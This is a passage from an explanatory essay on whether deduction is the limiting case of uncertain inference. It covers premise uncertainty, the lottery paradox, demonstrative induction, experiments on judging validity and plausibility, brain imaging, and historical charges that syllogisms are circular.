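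This worst case can occur. *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, by Adams and Levine, gives a partial converse: if an argument needs every one of its premises, the uncertainty of its conclusion can be as large as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, up to a maximum of 1. With a hundred premises, this happens if it is certain that exactly one is false and each is equally likely to be that one, so that each has probability 0.99. If the errors were independent, the probability that all hundred premises are true would be 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, which a reasoner needs grounds for making.

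The conclusion of an argument from many premises often remains probable because it does not require all of them to be true. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people, of whom 629 say they are Democrats. Suppose each report has an uncertainty of 0.01. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" follows from the reports but depends on all 1,000, so its probability has no guaranteed minimum above zero. "At least 600 are Democrats" is false only if 30 or more of the 629 reports are wrong. The expected number of wrong reports among the 629 is 6.29, so the probability of 30 or more is at most 6.29/30, or about 0.21. The weaker conclusion therefore has a probability of at least 0.79, even if the errors are not independent, and if they are independent it is almost certain. Adams and Levine call an inference *deceptively deductive* if it is valid but its credibility depends on an assumption of independence.

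Invalid arguments have no such limit on the loss. Edgington compares a test with a tennis competition. If Mary is 90 per cent likely to get a higher mark than John, and John is 80 per cent likely to get a higher mark than Sue, Mary must be at least 70 per cent likely to get a higher mark than Sue. But if Mary has a 90 per cent chance of beating John at tennis, and John has an 80 per cent chance of beating Sue, Mary's chance of beating Sue can be anything, including 0. Raising both figures to 99.9 per cent would not change this.

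The contrast gives the limit thesis a second, better-defended form. An argument is valid if and only if we can make its conclusion as close to certain as we like by making its premises certain enough. Deduction is still the limit case, but now the certainty of the premises approaches the limit, while the step from premises to conclusion is valid throughout.

### A million tickets

Mary's example of a valid argument that goes badly wrong is a lottery with a million tickets, one of which must win. Each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing, but the statements that each ticket will lose together imply that no ticket will win, which is false. The philosopher Henry Kyburg presented this as a paradox in the 1960s. If a probability of 0.999999 is enough for accepting a statement, and we may accept whatever follows from the statements we accept, then we have to accept that no ticket will win.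 An author faces the same difficulty when she believes each sentence of her book but says in the preface that it surely contains a mistake.

The lottery example counts against the limit thesis if the thesis implies that nearly certain statements behave almost like certain ones. Combining certain statements adds no uncertainty, even if there are a million of them. But combining nearly certain statements can add a little each time, until their conjunction has a probability of 0.

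By the theorem about uncertainties, valid arguments from nearly certain premises resemble deduction from certain ones only as long as they are short. For any fixed number of premises, some level of near-certainty in them is enough to guarantee that the conclusion is nearly certain. But if each premise has a fixed uncertainty, however small, the guarantee disappears once there are enough premises. With an uncertainty of 0.01 each, it disappears at a hundred premises, and with 0.000001, at a million. Long proofs can also be doubted even if their premises are certain, because someone may have made a mistake at one of the steps.

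Edgington concludes that people should have degrees of belief, since these explain why combining beliefs once is almost harmless but doing so a million times is not. The reply Kiefer takes from Gilbert Harman keeps outright belief but denies that anyone may infer that a given ticket will lose. Because the evidence favours no ticket over the others, an overall view that singles out that ticket as a loser is no more coherent than its rivals. This reply stops the paradox at its first premise, but it is hard to accept in ordinary life, because people who buy a ticket readily say they won't be able to afford a yacht.

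### Adding an assumption

An argument can also reach the end of the scale in one step, if someone adds a premise that excludes the remaining alternatives. The shopper's $10 left four possible purchases until we assumed that there were seven pieces of fruit. Magnus (2008), in *Demonstrative Induction and the Skeleton of Inference*, discusses philosophers who think that many important scientific arguments are *demonstrative inductions*, valid deductions from observations together with general constraints on theories. For example, if we take it as an observed fact that the speed of light is the same for everyone, and require the laws of physics to be the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, we can deduce the Lorentz transformations, the equations that relate one such observer's measurements of space and time to another's.

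A simpler example shows what the constraint contributes. Suppose a force falls to a quarter of its strength when the distance doubles. Infinitely many curves fit that result. But if the force is proportional to 1/rⁿ, where r is the distance, then 2ⁿ = 4 and n must be 2. Magnus cites work by Thomas Bonk on a nineteenth-century deduction of the inverse-square law of gravity, in which the theory was already in place and the data were needed only to determine the value of an unknown parameter.

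Shimon Ullman's 1979 theorem is a similar result about vision. It concerns four points on an object, not all in one plane, seen from so far away that perspective makes no difference. If the object is rigid, three different views determine the arrangement of the points, except that its mirror image in depth would produce the same views.

Counting measurements and unknowns shows what the rigidity assumption contributes. If we measure where three of the points appear relative to the fourth, each view gives two coordinates per point, so three views give 18 numbers. If the points can move independently, their depths can be different in every view, and the 18 numbers don't constrain any of these nine depths. If the object is rigid, nine numbers describe its shape and three describe each of the two turns between views, so there are 15 unknowns for 18 measurements.

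Because there are more measurements than unknowns, the views can also support the assumption that the object is rigid. Four points moving at random would have a probability of 0 of producing three views that exactly fit a rigid object, so views that do fit one are excellent evidence of rigidity. But as with the midpoint of the ruler, an event with a probability of 0 is still possible, and independently moving points could match a rigid object by coincidence. So although the shape can be deduced once rigidity is assumed, neither a theorist of vision nor a Bayesian visual system can deduce rigidity from the views alone.

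Arguments by elimination are open to a similar doubt. A detective who clears every suspect but one can deduce that the last one is guilty, provided that the list of suspects is complete. Magnus points out that elimination cannot establish that its own list is complete, since this would need another argument by elimination with another list. The searcher's key, for example, may have fallen down a drain. Suppose she gives "somewhere else" a starting probability of 0.01 and splits the rest equally between the coat and the car, and that an unlocked garage is as likely with the key somewhere else as with the key in the coat. Even if the garage is always locked when the key is in the car, finding it unlocked raises the probability that the key is in the coat only to 0.495/0.505, or about 0.98. A stricter rule about the garage cannot raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about whether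 the list is complete.

Philosophers disagree about how much demonstrative induction achieves. Michela Massimi thinks it demystifies underdetermination, because scientists derive the theory they choose from the phenomena and the accepted constraints. John Worrall replies that the support is always conditional, since it is conclusive only for people who already accept the general framework. John Norton grants that the constraints rest on other facts and those on still others, but he considers this no worse than ordinary scientific practice. Magnus agrees with Norton that scientists who accept the premises ought to accept the conclusion, but he denies that deriving it makes them any safer than reaching it by an inductive rule would.

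### Is every inference a deduction?

Adding the premise "if the other premises are true, then so is the conclusion" turns any uncertain inference into a deduction. The searcher who knows that the garage is unlocked and that the drawer is empty could add "if so, the key is in the coat", which makes her argument valid. But since she already knows the "if" part, the new premise is true exactly when the key is in the coat, so its probability is 0.91. The 9 per cent risk of error has moved from her inference to the new premise.

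Magnus argues that a reasoner takes on the same risk whether an argument is put in deductive or inductive form. One can turn an inductive argument into a deduction by adding premises, and a deduction from uncertain premises into an inductive argument by starting instead from the instrument readings that support those premises. He concludes that scientific inference is in essence neither deductive nor inductive. Norton suspects that people judge explicit premises better than they judge rules, which would be a practical reason to prefer deductions, but Magnus knows of no evidence for this.

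A less artificial way of making the reduction moves the uncertainty into the conclusion as well. Kyburg (2013), in *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions*, gives an example with two types of urn. Sixty per cent of the urns are type I, in which nine balls in ten are black. The rest are type II, in which two in ten are black. Someone draws a black ball from an urn chosen at random. The probability that the urn is type I is (0.6 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.54/0.62 ≈ 0.87. Kyburg emphasises that this inference is pure deduction, because anyone who accepts the figures and the draw must accept "the probability is 0.87". In the same way, "the probability of the coat is 0.91" follows strictly from the searcher's figures.

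"The urn is of type I" does not follow, however, and Kyburg thinks people need unqualified conclusions of this sort. Someone deciding whether to hold a picnic may know how likely rain is at each air pressure, but she has only her barometer reading. She infers the pressure from the reading and then uses it as a premise. Kyburg shows that she could instead include the barometer's possible errors in the calculation and never accept a particular pressure. He argues against always doing this, on the grounds that people don't argue that way, it takes a great deal of computing, and allowing uncertain steps is often simpler. The amount of computing grows quickly, since a full set of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no questions has to cover 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion.

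Kyburg says that when someone accepts an unqualified conclusion, she is not taking any alternative seriously in that context. This is different from having no alternative. The barometer may be faulty, but the picnicker has set that possibility aside, as Lewis's drinker set aside the glasses in the rest of the world. Kyburg's *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference* (2013) gives uncertain steps formal standards of their own, although they are "invalid" by the standards of deduction.

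Several philosophers have nonetheless defended *deductivism*, the view that all good inference is deductive. Trudy Govier, in *The Great Divide*, contrasts it with the traditional view that there are exactly two kinds of argument. Rea (2005), in *Hume's problem, epistemic deductivism and the validation of induction*, argues that a fully spelled-out argument should be valid. When two people disagree about whether some evidence supports a hypothesis, Rea says, they disagree about a further claim linking the evidence to the hypothesis, and that claim belongs among the premises. This helps debate because both sides can agree that the argument is valid and concentrate on the claim in dispute.

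Silva goes further and argues that every coherent inference must be deductive. On this view, patterns such as *modus ponens* (from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B") are requirements that inferences must meet, not inferences themselves. A reasoner who draws a conclusion should regard her premises as sufficient for it within some range of possibilities. A searcher who thinks the key is probably in the coat has not ruled out the car, so her premises are sufficient only if the range leaves out the car or the conclusion contains "probably". Silva thus accommodates uncertain inferences by adjusting the range or the conclusion, while Magnus does so by adjusting the premises.

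If deductivism were right, every inference would be deductive, so there would be no scale of inferences with deduction at the end. Inferences would still differ, but in how certain their premises are. Both descriptions rank the glimpse of the coat and the argument from the garage in the same order, and the choice between them does not affect how likely the searcher is to find her key.

### Following from and inferring

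The premises of an inference cannot include everything the inference requires. In a story by Lewis Carroll, Achilles tries to make a tortoise accept a conclusion, Z, that follows from two statements, A and B. The tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, "if A and B are true, then Z is true", but the tortoise still does not accept Z. Achilles keeps adding premises of this kind, and the list never ends. A common lesson drawn from the story is that logic must contain rules as well as truths.

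Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, draws a different lesson from Carroll's story of the tortoise. The tortoise could accept a rule and still not act on it. He lacks a disposition to draw conclusions, and people need one for every kind of inference, including guesses about the weather. Harman therefore thinks the story shows nothing special about logic.

This is part of Harman's broader case against a deductive kind of inference, which starts from his view that reasoning is a change in beliefs. *Modus ponens* holds without exception, but the corresponding advice, "if you believe A, and you believe that if A then B, then believe B", is sometimes bad. If B is absurd, one should give up A or the conditional instead. B may also be too trivial to bother with, since people have limited memories and no reason to fill them with the endless consequences of their beliefs.

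He also finds exceptions to the rule that one should avoid inconsistent beliefs. Someone who notices that her beliefs conflict may have no time to work out which to drop, and it may be sensible to keep them all for a while. In classical logic, everything follows from inconsistent premises, because no situation makes them all true, so there can be no counterexample. MacIver, in *The problem of deduction*, imagines someone who believes that all swans are white, that a certain bird is a swan, and that this bird is black. These beliefs entail that eating cabbage makes people immortal, but nobody should come to believe that as a result. Harman and Kulkarni (2009), in *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"*, therefore call it misleading to compare induction with deduction at all, since induction is a method for changing beliefs and deduction is a relation between statements.

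This is the most serious objection to the limit thesis because it does not depend on any of the numbers. The searcher can have four premises that leave only the coat and still be right to doubt one of them. If she were wearing the coat and knew its pockets were empty, the premises would exclude every alternative to a conclusion she ought to reject.

The thesis can survive as a more modest claim about support. Premises support a conclusion more or less strongly, and if they imply it, they support it completely on any set of weights. What a person should believe depends on this support and on everything else she knows, just as the probability of the coat depended on her starting odds. Harman's own theory of inference even favours some kind of continuum, because he thinks all inference is one process. On Kiefer's reading of Boghossian, deduction and induction differ only in whether the reasoner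 requires the premises to guarantee the conclusion or merely to make it probable.

Harman himself admitted to feeling, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have a special role in reasoning, and he suggested that implications matter to reasoners because they help to explain things. If the searcher wonders why the garage is unlocked, the fact that this follows from something else she believes may be a reason to keep believing it. The argument about belief also does not settle how people judge support when asked about it directly. In experiments on uncertain premises, Cruz de Echeverria Loebell (2018, *On the role of deduction in reasoning from uncertain premises*) found that certainty could be understood as the endpoint of a common scale for degrees of belief.

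## Do people judge validity and likelihood on one scale?

The limit thesis is about how strongly premises support a conclusion, so it could be true even if people judged validity and likelihood in two unrelated ways. To test how people judge them, psychologists since 2001 have given the same arguments to two groups and asked one whether the conclusion must be true and the other whether it is plausible.

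### What one scale predicts

One possibility is that people judge every argument on a single scale of strength, from worthless to completely compelling. They call the conclusion plausible if the argument passes a certain point on the scale, and necessary only if it passes a higher one. Heit and Rotello (2005), in *Are There Two Kinds of Reasoning?*, call this the *criterion-shift account*, because asking whether a conclusion is necessary rather than plausible changes only the cut-off, or criterion, and not how strong the argument seems.

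On this account, both groups should rank the arguments in the same order. If more people accept argument A than argument B as necessary, more should also accept A than B as plausible. The distance between A and B should also be the same for both groups, because changing the cut-off does not change where the arguments fall on the scale.

### Jill in the mud

In *Two Kinds of Reasoning* (2001), the psychologist Lance Rips tested whether people rank arguments in the same order when judging deductive correctness as when judging inductive strength. One argument went from "Jill rolls in the mud and gets clean" to "Jill rolls in the mud." It is valid because the conclusion repeats part of the premise, but the premise is absurd. Another went from "Jill rolls in the mud" to "Jill rolls in the mud and gets dirty." It is invalid, but it describes what usually happens. People judging deductive correctness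 accepted arguments of the first type more often, and people judging inductive strength accepted the second type more often. Rips concluded that people have distinct ways of evaluating arguments.

Heit and Rotello suggested how the single-scale account could still hold. People asked about plausibility may use more of what they know than people asked about validity, such as the fact that rolling in mud tends to make people dirty. The two groups could then be using the same scale to judge different information.

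This reply fails if the scale is the probability of the conclusion given the premises. Given that Jill rolled in the mud and got clean, the probability that she rolled in the mud is 1, and background knowledge cannot raise the probability of the other argument's conclusion above 1. People who ranked the other argument higher must have doubted the strange premise, or judged something other than the probability of the conclusion given the premise.

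The reversal may also depend on Rips's materials. Lassiter and Goodman (2012), in *How many kinds of reasoning?*, found no such reversal in their own experiment and report that Heit and Rotello found none either. But those experiments used unfamiliar or meaningless properties, so participants could make much less use of background knowledge.

### Measuring the distance

To keep background knowledge out, Heit and Rotello replaced Rips's events with letters, as in "Jill does D and Jill does R, therefore Jill does D". They gave 80 students eight arguments each, four valid and four invalid. Half the students judged whether the premises necessarily made the conclusion true, and the other half judged whether the premises made it plausible. Students judging necessity accepted 89 per cent of the valid arguments and 22 per cent of the invalid ones, while those judging plausibility accepted 93 per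 cent and 55 per cent.

Heit and Rotello measured the distance with d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic from research on detecting faint signals. If impressions of valid and invalid arguments form two bell curves of equal width, d′ is the distance between their centres in units of that width. To calculate it, one converts each acceptance rate into a position on a standard bell curve and subtracts the lower position from the higher. For the group judging necessity, 89 per cent corresponds to 1.23 and 22 per cent to −0.77, so d′ is 2.00. For the group judging plausibility, it is 1.48 − 0.13 = 1.35. Heit and Rotello instead calculated d′ for each student and averaged the results, which gave 1.68 for necessity and 0.93 for plausibility.

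A second experiment, with 96 students, used arguments about categories. The table shows the percentage of arguments of each type that students accepted, with one example of each.

| Example | Accepted as valid | Accepted as strong |
|---|---|---|
| All birds have property C, so all robins do | 94 | 90 |
| All birds have property D, so all penguins do | 89 | 85 |
| All robins have property E, so all birds do | 25 | 60 |
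| All penguins have property F, so all birds do | 24 | 53 |

d′ was again higher for necessity, at 1.69 against 0.78. Heit and Rotello concluded that a change of cut-off could not explain the difference, although they thought it too early to rule out a single process. But the four types come in the same order in both columns, so the experiment contradicts the criterion-shift account only on how far apart the types are.

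The evidence about distance (d′) depends on valid arguments that people rejected. If d′ had been 2.00 for both groups in the first experiment, students who accepted 55 per cent of the invalid arguments as plausible should have accepted 98 per cent of the valid ones. They accepted 93 per cent, so they rejected about 11 of 160 instead of 3. A few careless answers could explain the difference. By the same calculation, the shortfall was larger in the second experiment, 88 per cent instead of 99.

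The assumption of equal widths is also doubtful. The students' confidence ratings for their answers suggest that impressions of valid arguments are between 1.2 and 1.7 times as spread out as impressions of invalid ones. With unequal widths, d′ can change when only the cut-off moves. One scale would reproduce all four acceptance rates in the first experiment exactly, but only if the curve for valid arguments were 3.6 times as wide as the curve for invalid ones, far more than the ratings suggest.

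Lages (2024), in *A hierarchical signal detection model with unequal variance for binary responses*, re-analysed this experiment without assuming equal widths and estimated a distance of 4.19 for necessity (95 per cent interval 2.76 to 6.12) and 2.64 for plausibility (1.46 to 3.98). The distance is again larger for necessity, but the intervals overlap, and Lages notes that eight arguments per student give very coarse rates.

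### One probability, several words

Lassiter and Goodman argue that the difference comes from the meanings of "necessary" and "plausible". They assume that people have a single measure of strength, the probability *p* of the conclusion given the premises. In their model, the chance that someone agrees that the conclusion is plausible, likely or necessary is *p* raised to a power α, and each word has its own α. A higher α makes agreement less likely, and the effect can be large. If *p* is 0 or 1, α has no effect.

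Lassiter and Goodman also allow for some random answers. Suppose people answer at random a tenth of the time, and that valid arguments have a *p* of 1 and invalid ones a *p* of 0.5.

| α of the word | Invalid arguments accepted | Valid arguments accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 76% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 1.64 |
| 3 | 16% | 95% | 2.63 |

The arguments have the same probabilities in every row, yet d′ nearly triples. So a difference in d′ between two questions is not enough to show that people reason about them in different ways.

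Another interpretation of the formula is that people agree when *p* exceeds a threshold, and that the threshold for a word varies from one occasion to another. An α of 3 then corresponds to an average threshold of 0.75, and an α of 1/3 to an average of 0.25. The cut-off for "necessary" is still stricter, but it is no longer a fixed point.

To test the model, Lassiter and Goodman put the word into the conclusion, as in "So, it is plausible that horses have enzyme X". They analysed 10,185 judgments by 485 people, each of whom saw several different words. With "necessary", people accepted 82 per cent of valid arguments and 41 per cent of invalid ones; with "plausible", they accepted 94 and 82 per cent. This gave a d′ of 1.15 for "necessary" and 0.63 for "plausible". Changing only this word produced the kind of difference that Heit and Rotello had found. The estimates of α rose from "possible"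 through "plausible", "probable" and "likely" to "certain" and "necessary", and the last two were almost equal.

The model is flexible because each word has its own α, but that α has to work for every argument, weak or strong. Depending on the word, the model accounted for between 32 and 60 per cent of the variation in acceptance across arguments. Even one random half of the data predicted the other half only slightly better.

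Lassiter and Goodman suggest a process that would produce these powers. People may imagine a few situations in which the premises are true and agree if the conclusion is true in all of them. If the conclusion is true in 90 per cent of those situations, a person who imagines one will agree 90 per cent of the time, but a person who imagines five will agree only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). People may imagine more situations when asked whether a conclusion is necessary than when asked whether it is plausible. With less time they could imagine fewer, so their judgments of necessity should become more like their judgments of plausibility. Heit and Rotello found this in experiments that limited response time.

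### When does an interaction show two processes?

Many psychologists explain such results with *dual-process* theories, which distinguish fast thinking, based on associations and background knowledge, from slow, deliberate analysis. On these theories, deductive judgments depend more on analysis and inductive judgments more on association. The usual evidence is an interaction, in which some factor affects one kind of judgment more than the other.

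Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, point out that this inference assumes acceptance rates rise in a straight line with whatever underlies them. The rates probably do not, because they cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent. A difference in strength that raises acceptance from 24 to 92 per cent on one question may raise it only from 57 to 88 per cent on another, because acceptance on the second question starts closer to 100 per cent.

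*State-trace analysis* assumes only that acceptance never falls when the underlying quantity rises, without requiring a straight line. The researcher plots each type of argument as a point, with its acceptance rates on the two questions as coordinates. If the points lie on a curve that never turns down, one underlying quantity is enough to explain them. The four types of argument in Heit and Rotello's second experiment pass this test because their acceptance rates come in the same order for both questions. A reversal like the one Rips reported would fail it if it were too large to be due to chance.

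Hayes, Stephens and colleagues (2018), in *The dimensionality of reasoning*, applied the method to their own three experiments. They varied whether arguments were valid and whether their conclusions were believable, and also examined memory load, working-memory capacity and decision time. Validity affected judgments of necessity more than judgments of plausibility, while believability affected judgments of plausibility more. People with less working-memory capacity were less sensitive to validity and more sensitive to believability. A single underlying dimension was enough to explain the results of each experiment, although dual-process theorists would also predict these effects.

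Stephens, Matzke and Hayes then ran 16 tests on data from nine papers that leading dual-process theorists had cited as crucial evidence. For three of the tests, the papers reported how much individual answers varied, and none of these three gave significant evidence of a second dimension. For the other 13, Stephens, Matzke and Hayes had to assume a standard deviation. With 0.10, which they call optimistic, six tests were significant, and with 0.20 or 0.30 none were. Failing to find a second dimension does not prove that there is only one, especially when the data are noisy, but the papers provided much weaker evidence for two processes than their readers had supposed.

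Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2018), in *Are there two processes in reasoning?*, tested families of models with a related method, *signed difference analysis*. As Matroid Union's *Signed difference analysis* explains, in such models the factors an experimenter changes affect the responses she measures through latent variables, such as the strength of an argument, which she usually can't measure. The method uses only the direction in which each response changes. Many models rule out certain combinations of directions, and if one of those combinations reliably occurs, the model is wrong.

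Suppose people judge necessity and plausibility on one scale of strength, with a separate cut-off for each. If a change in experimental conditions makes people judging plausibility accept more invalid arguments and fewer valid ones, the valid and invalid arguments must have moved closer together on the scale. The same change cannot make people judging necessity accept fewer invalid arguments and more valid ones, because that would require the arguments to move apart. This holds however the cut-offs move.

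Stephens, Dunn and Hayes used three sets of data, including one from Singmann and Klauer (2011) that had looked like strong evidence for two processes. In Singmann and Klauer's experiments, arguments with "if" were either valid but implausible or plausible but invalid, and validity and plausibility had opposite patterns of influence on deductive and inductive judgments, a *double dissociation*. The three sets together ruled out every testable model with two dimensions, and the only testable model that could account for all of them had one dimension of strength and independent cut-offs for the two questions. The result does not rule out a two-process model flexible enough to permit every combination of directions in which the judgments could change, because no data could contradict it.

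Their own experiment shows how the two methods can disagree. They varied participants' beliefs about how common valid arguments were. In Stephens, Dunn and Hayes's supplementary analysis, a conventional test on one group of arguments found that validity affected answers to the two questions to different extents (p = 0.017). The one-dimensional model could account for this interaction, although researchers had often taken interactions of this kind as a sign of two processes.

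Experiments published in 2020 tried to separate the two processes by training them. Some participants were trained in logic, to strengthen deliberate analysis when they judged necessity, and some received training that encouraged them to use their beliefs when they judged plausibility. The logic training made people better at telling valid from invalid arguments, and in the second of two experiments the training affected the two kinds of judgment differently. A one-dimensional model still accounted for the results, so the training may have moved valid and invalid arguments further apart on one scale without creating a second scale.

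These results favour one scale as an account of people's answers, but they are weaker evidence about how people reach those answers. A person might assess an argument in two quite different ways and combine the assessments into one impression of strength, and her answers would then vary along one dimension.

### What brain imaging adds

If deduction and induction used different parts of the brain, that could be evidence for two processes. Goel and Dolan (2004), in *Differential involvement of left prefrontal cortex in inductive and deductive reasoning*, scanned 16 people while they did both kinds of task. Both tasks activated a network in the frontal, parietal and occipital areas. Within it, the left inferior frontal gyrus was more active in deduction, and part of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was more active in induction. Goel and Dolan connected the first region with language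 and working memory, and the second with the use of general knowledge.

Heit (2015), in *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning*, reviews four studies that compared the two kinds of task, including this one. All four found somewhat different patterns of brain activity, and three of them gave participants the same materials with different questions. Heit thinks the studies make a good case for two processes, with reservations. One is that activity may differ between the tasks because people say "yes" at different rates. This could matter a lot here, since people judging plausibility accept many more invalid arguments.

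The studies also disagree about where in the brain deduction takes place. Goel and Dolan found it mainly on the left, while an earlier study by Parsons and Osherson had found deduction on the right and induction on the left. A 2011 meta-analysis of 28 imaging studies by Prado and colleagues found a core network for deduction, mostly on the left, and other areas that varied with the type of argument. Arguments about relations, such as "taller than", also engaged the right middle frontal gyrus and both sides of the parietal cortex. Prado and colleagues concluded that no single system carries out all deduction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined 38 articles in *Deductive-reasoning brain networks* (2020) and also found the most consistent activity on the left.

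Oaksford (2015), in *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm*, suggests that the core network mainly supports uncertain reasoning and that deduction is at best a limiting case, in which the probabilities go to 0 or 1. Prado and colleagues explained the network using the idea of a "left brain interpreter", which Oaksford notes comes mainly from research on how people fill in missing information. For example, people who hear that Tweety is a bird assume that she can fly. Such inferences are defeasible, since Tweety may be an ostrich. Oaksford's suggestion applies the limit thesis to the brain, but the scans cannot confirm it because, as he argues, whether brain activity is taken to reflect deduction or probability estimation depends on which theory of the task one accepts.

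Scans also can't show whether a task needs the areas it activates. Researchers can investigate this by studying brain damage or by stimulating the brain. Fresnoza, Büsche and colleagues (2024), in *Partially dissociative role of the left inferior frontal gyrus*, passed a weak current through the two regions that Goel and Dolan had distinguished. Stimulating the supposed deduction area made people slower at easy deductive arguments but also less accurate at some easy inductive ones. Stimulating the supposed induction area affected only induction. The two experiments had 20 and 21 participants, and because there was no comparison task, the effects might come from memory or attention.

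Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, tested 247 patients with damage to one side of the brain. Some questions had a definite answer. For example, if Mary is braver than John and John is braver than Michael, Mary is braver than Michael. Other questions had no definite answer. If Sarah is smarter than both Diane and Heather, either Diane or Heather could be the smarter one. Patients with damage to the right frontal lobe did worse than those with damage to the left frontal lobe on the questions without a definite answer, but not on the others. Only six of the 24 questions had no definite answer, but a smaller study by Goel and colleagues had found the same weakness.

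This difference is separate from the one psychologists had been testing, because the patients were judging what follows in both cases. It suggests that recognizing that the premises leave two alternatives open may require something that following a chain of premises to its only possible conclusion does not.

*Distinctive Delta and Theta Responses in Deductive and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2025) reports another contrast, in brain waves. Researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 people as they judged conclusions, and slow rhythms (delta and theta waves) differed between deductive and probabilistic reasoning. The participants were also faster and more accurate at deduction, so the difference in rhythms may reflect how hard the problems were.

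### Elimination without explicit reasoning

The chimpanzees that went to the second cup did not have to judge an argument, and neither do infants. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues reported in 2018 that infants of 12 and 19 months seem to work out by elimination what is in a cup. The infants watched animations in which two objects with identical tops went behind a screen. A cup scooped up one of them, leaving only its top visible, and then the other came into view, which settled which object was in the cup. The infants looked longer when the cup turned out to hold the wrong object, and their pupils widened when they could have worked out the answer.

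Looking longer is a sign of surprise, but an infant who merely expected one object would be surprised to see another, even if she had not ruled it out. Widened pupils suggest that she was doing some mental work at the right moment, which is more than the chimpanzees' choices showed, but they do not show whether she thought the answer was certain or only likely.

Adults may also make some deductions without noticing. In 2012 Reverberi and colleagues showed people an "if" premise about numbers, briefly flashed a second premise, and then asked whether a new number was odd or even. People answered faster when the number followed from the premises by modus ponens, even if they reported no awareness of the second premise. They did not answer faster when the first premise used "or" and the number followed by elimination. Although infants may eliminate alternatives before they can speak, this experiment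 gives no evidence that adults do it unconsciously.

### Judgments and validity

In *Inductive Reasoning*, Feeney and Heit describe two ways to distinguish deduction from induction, by the type of problem and by the process someone uses to solve it. People can use either process on either type of problem. Validity is a property of the problem. Heit and Rotello classified their arguments as valid or invalid before any student answered, and they needed that classification to calculate d′.

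Whether an argument is valid does not depend on how often people accept it. Students were slightly less willing to accept that penguins have a property of all birds than that robins do, but both conclusions follow because robins and penguins are both birds. In a quarter of the answers about robins and birds, people judged an invalid argument valid. If Lassiter and Goodman are right, people even treat some valid arguments as strong but not certain.

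Experimenters have to settle what the premises mean before they can sort the arguments. Oaksford points out that "to the left of" depends on the frame of reference. If Ann is to the left of Ben and Ben is to the left of Carl, then Ann is to the left of Carl when they are standing in a row, but not necessarily when they are sitting around a table. A participant who rejects the conclusion may be picturing people around a table and reasoning correctly.

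The experiments can show whether validity is the end-point of the scale that people use. Under Lassiter and Goodman's proposal about imagined situations, someone who imagines 20 situations will find no exception 98 per cent of the time if the conclusion is true in 999 out of 1,000. She would also find none if the argument were valid, so she could hardly ever distinguish the two. Imagining more situations would help with this case but not with rarer exceptions. To find out that there are no exceptions, she has to notice something about the argument itself, for example that "Jill does D" is already part of "Jill does D and Jill does R".

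## If nothing is left open, what can a valid conclusion add?

"Jill does D" is plainly part of "Jill does D and Jill does R", so nobody learns anything about Jill by inferring the first from the second. The searcher's argument about the key is less obvious, but its conclusion also ruled out no possibility that the premises had left open. Critics of logic have argued since antiquity that every valid deduction is like this, and that people who deduce are arguing in a circle or wasting their time.

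### The charge of circularity

Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sextus Empiricus*, 2014), made this charge against Aristotle's followers. Their logic dealt with *syllogisms*, arguments in which two premises share a term that does not appear in the conclusion. One syllogism he attacked was "Every human is animate, Socrates is human, so Socrates is animate."

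Bobzien (2026) explains in *Sextus Empiricus on Peripatetic Syllogistic* that Sextus argued against Aristotle's followers, the Peripatetics, using their own teaching. They held that people establish general statements by induction, for example by observing that Socrates, Plato, Dio and others are animate and concluding that every human is. But the syllogism then uses this general statement to prove that Socrates is animate, which was part of the evidence for it.

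Sextus also borrowed one of the school's examples, the crocodile. Most animals open their mouths by moving the lower jaw, but the ancients wrongly believed that crocodiles move the upper one. A single exception makes a general statement false, so it can seem that nobody may assert "every human is animate" before checking every human, including Socrates.

Bobzien calls this refutation fallacious, because induction does not establish its results by necessity. People can accept the general statement after looking at some humans and then apply it to Socrates, whom they have never examined. This avoids the circle, but they could be wrong. Sextus objects elsewhere that an induction from some cases is insecure, and that an induction from all of them is impossible because there is no end to the cases.

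John Stuart Mill made a different charge in *A System of Logic* (1843), one that does not depend on how anyone finds out that a general statement is true. He argued that "All men are mortal" is about every man who has lived, is living or will live, so anyone who asserts it and grants that Socrates is a man has already asserted that Socrates is mortal. The syllogism therefore assumes its own conclusion, which is *petitio principii*, or begging the question. According to the Logic Museum, a website on the history of logic, Mill was following Thomas Browne and George Campbell. The objection was familiar by then, and an article in *Blackwood's Edinburgh Magazine* in October 1843 summarised the critics' view that once someone admits the general premise, the rest is a circle in which one "may get giddy".

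Mill still thought syllogisms were useful. He argued that the real inference goes from particular cases to other particular cases. People have seen many others die, and they infer that the Duke of Wellington, who was alive when Mill wrote, will die too. "All men are mortal" is a note that records this evidence and licenses similar inferences in future. Applying it to the Duke is like consulting one's notes. The inference is not circular, because the Duke's death is not part of the evidence.

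Writing down the general statement also provides a check on the inference. In Mill's example, a Roman who has lived under several good emperors expects the next one, Commodus, to rule justly. If he asks whether the same evidence would support "all Roman emperors are just rulers", he will remember Nero and Domitian and become more cautious.

Mill's account defends the syllogism by placing everything new outside it. The step that goes beyond the evidence is an induction, which can lead to a false conclusion, and in the deductive step that follows we only read off a result. The account also fits some general statements better than others, because people do not learn every general truth by collecting instances. Some are certain before anyone has looked at a particular case.

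Duncombe's *The Scandal of Deduction and Aristotle’s Method for Discovering Syllogisms* uses the premise that any number is a product of primes to infer that ten is a product of primes. (The premise holds for whole numbers above 1, if a prime counts as a product of one prime.) The proof of this premise does not examine any particular number. If there were exceptions, the smallest would not be prime, so it would be the product of two smaller numbers. Those numbers would both be products of primes, because they are smaller than the smallest exception. The exception would then be a product of primes too, so there can be no exceptions.

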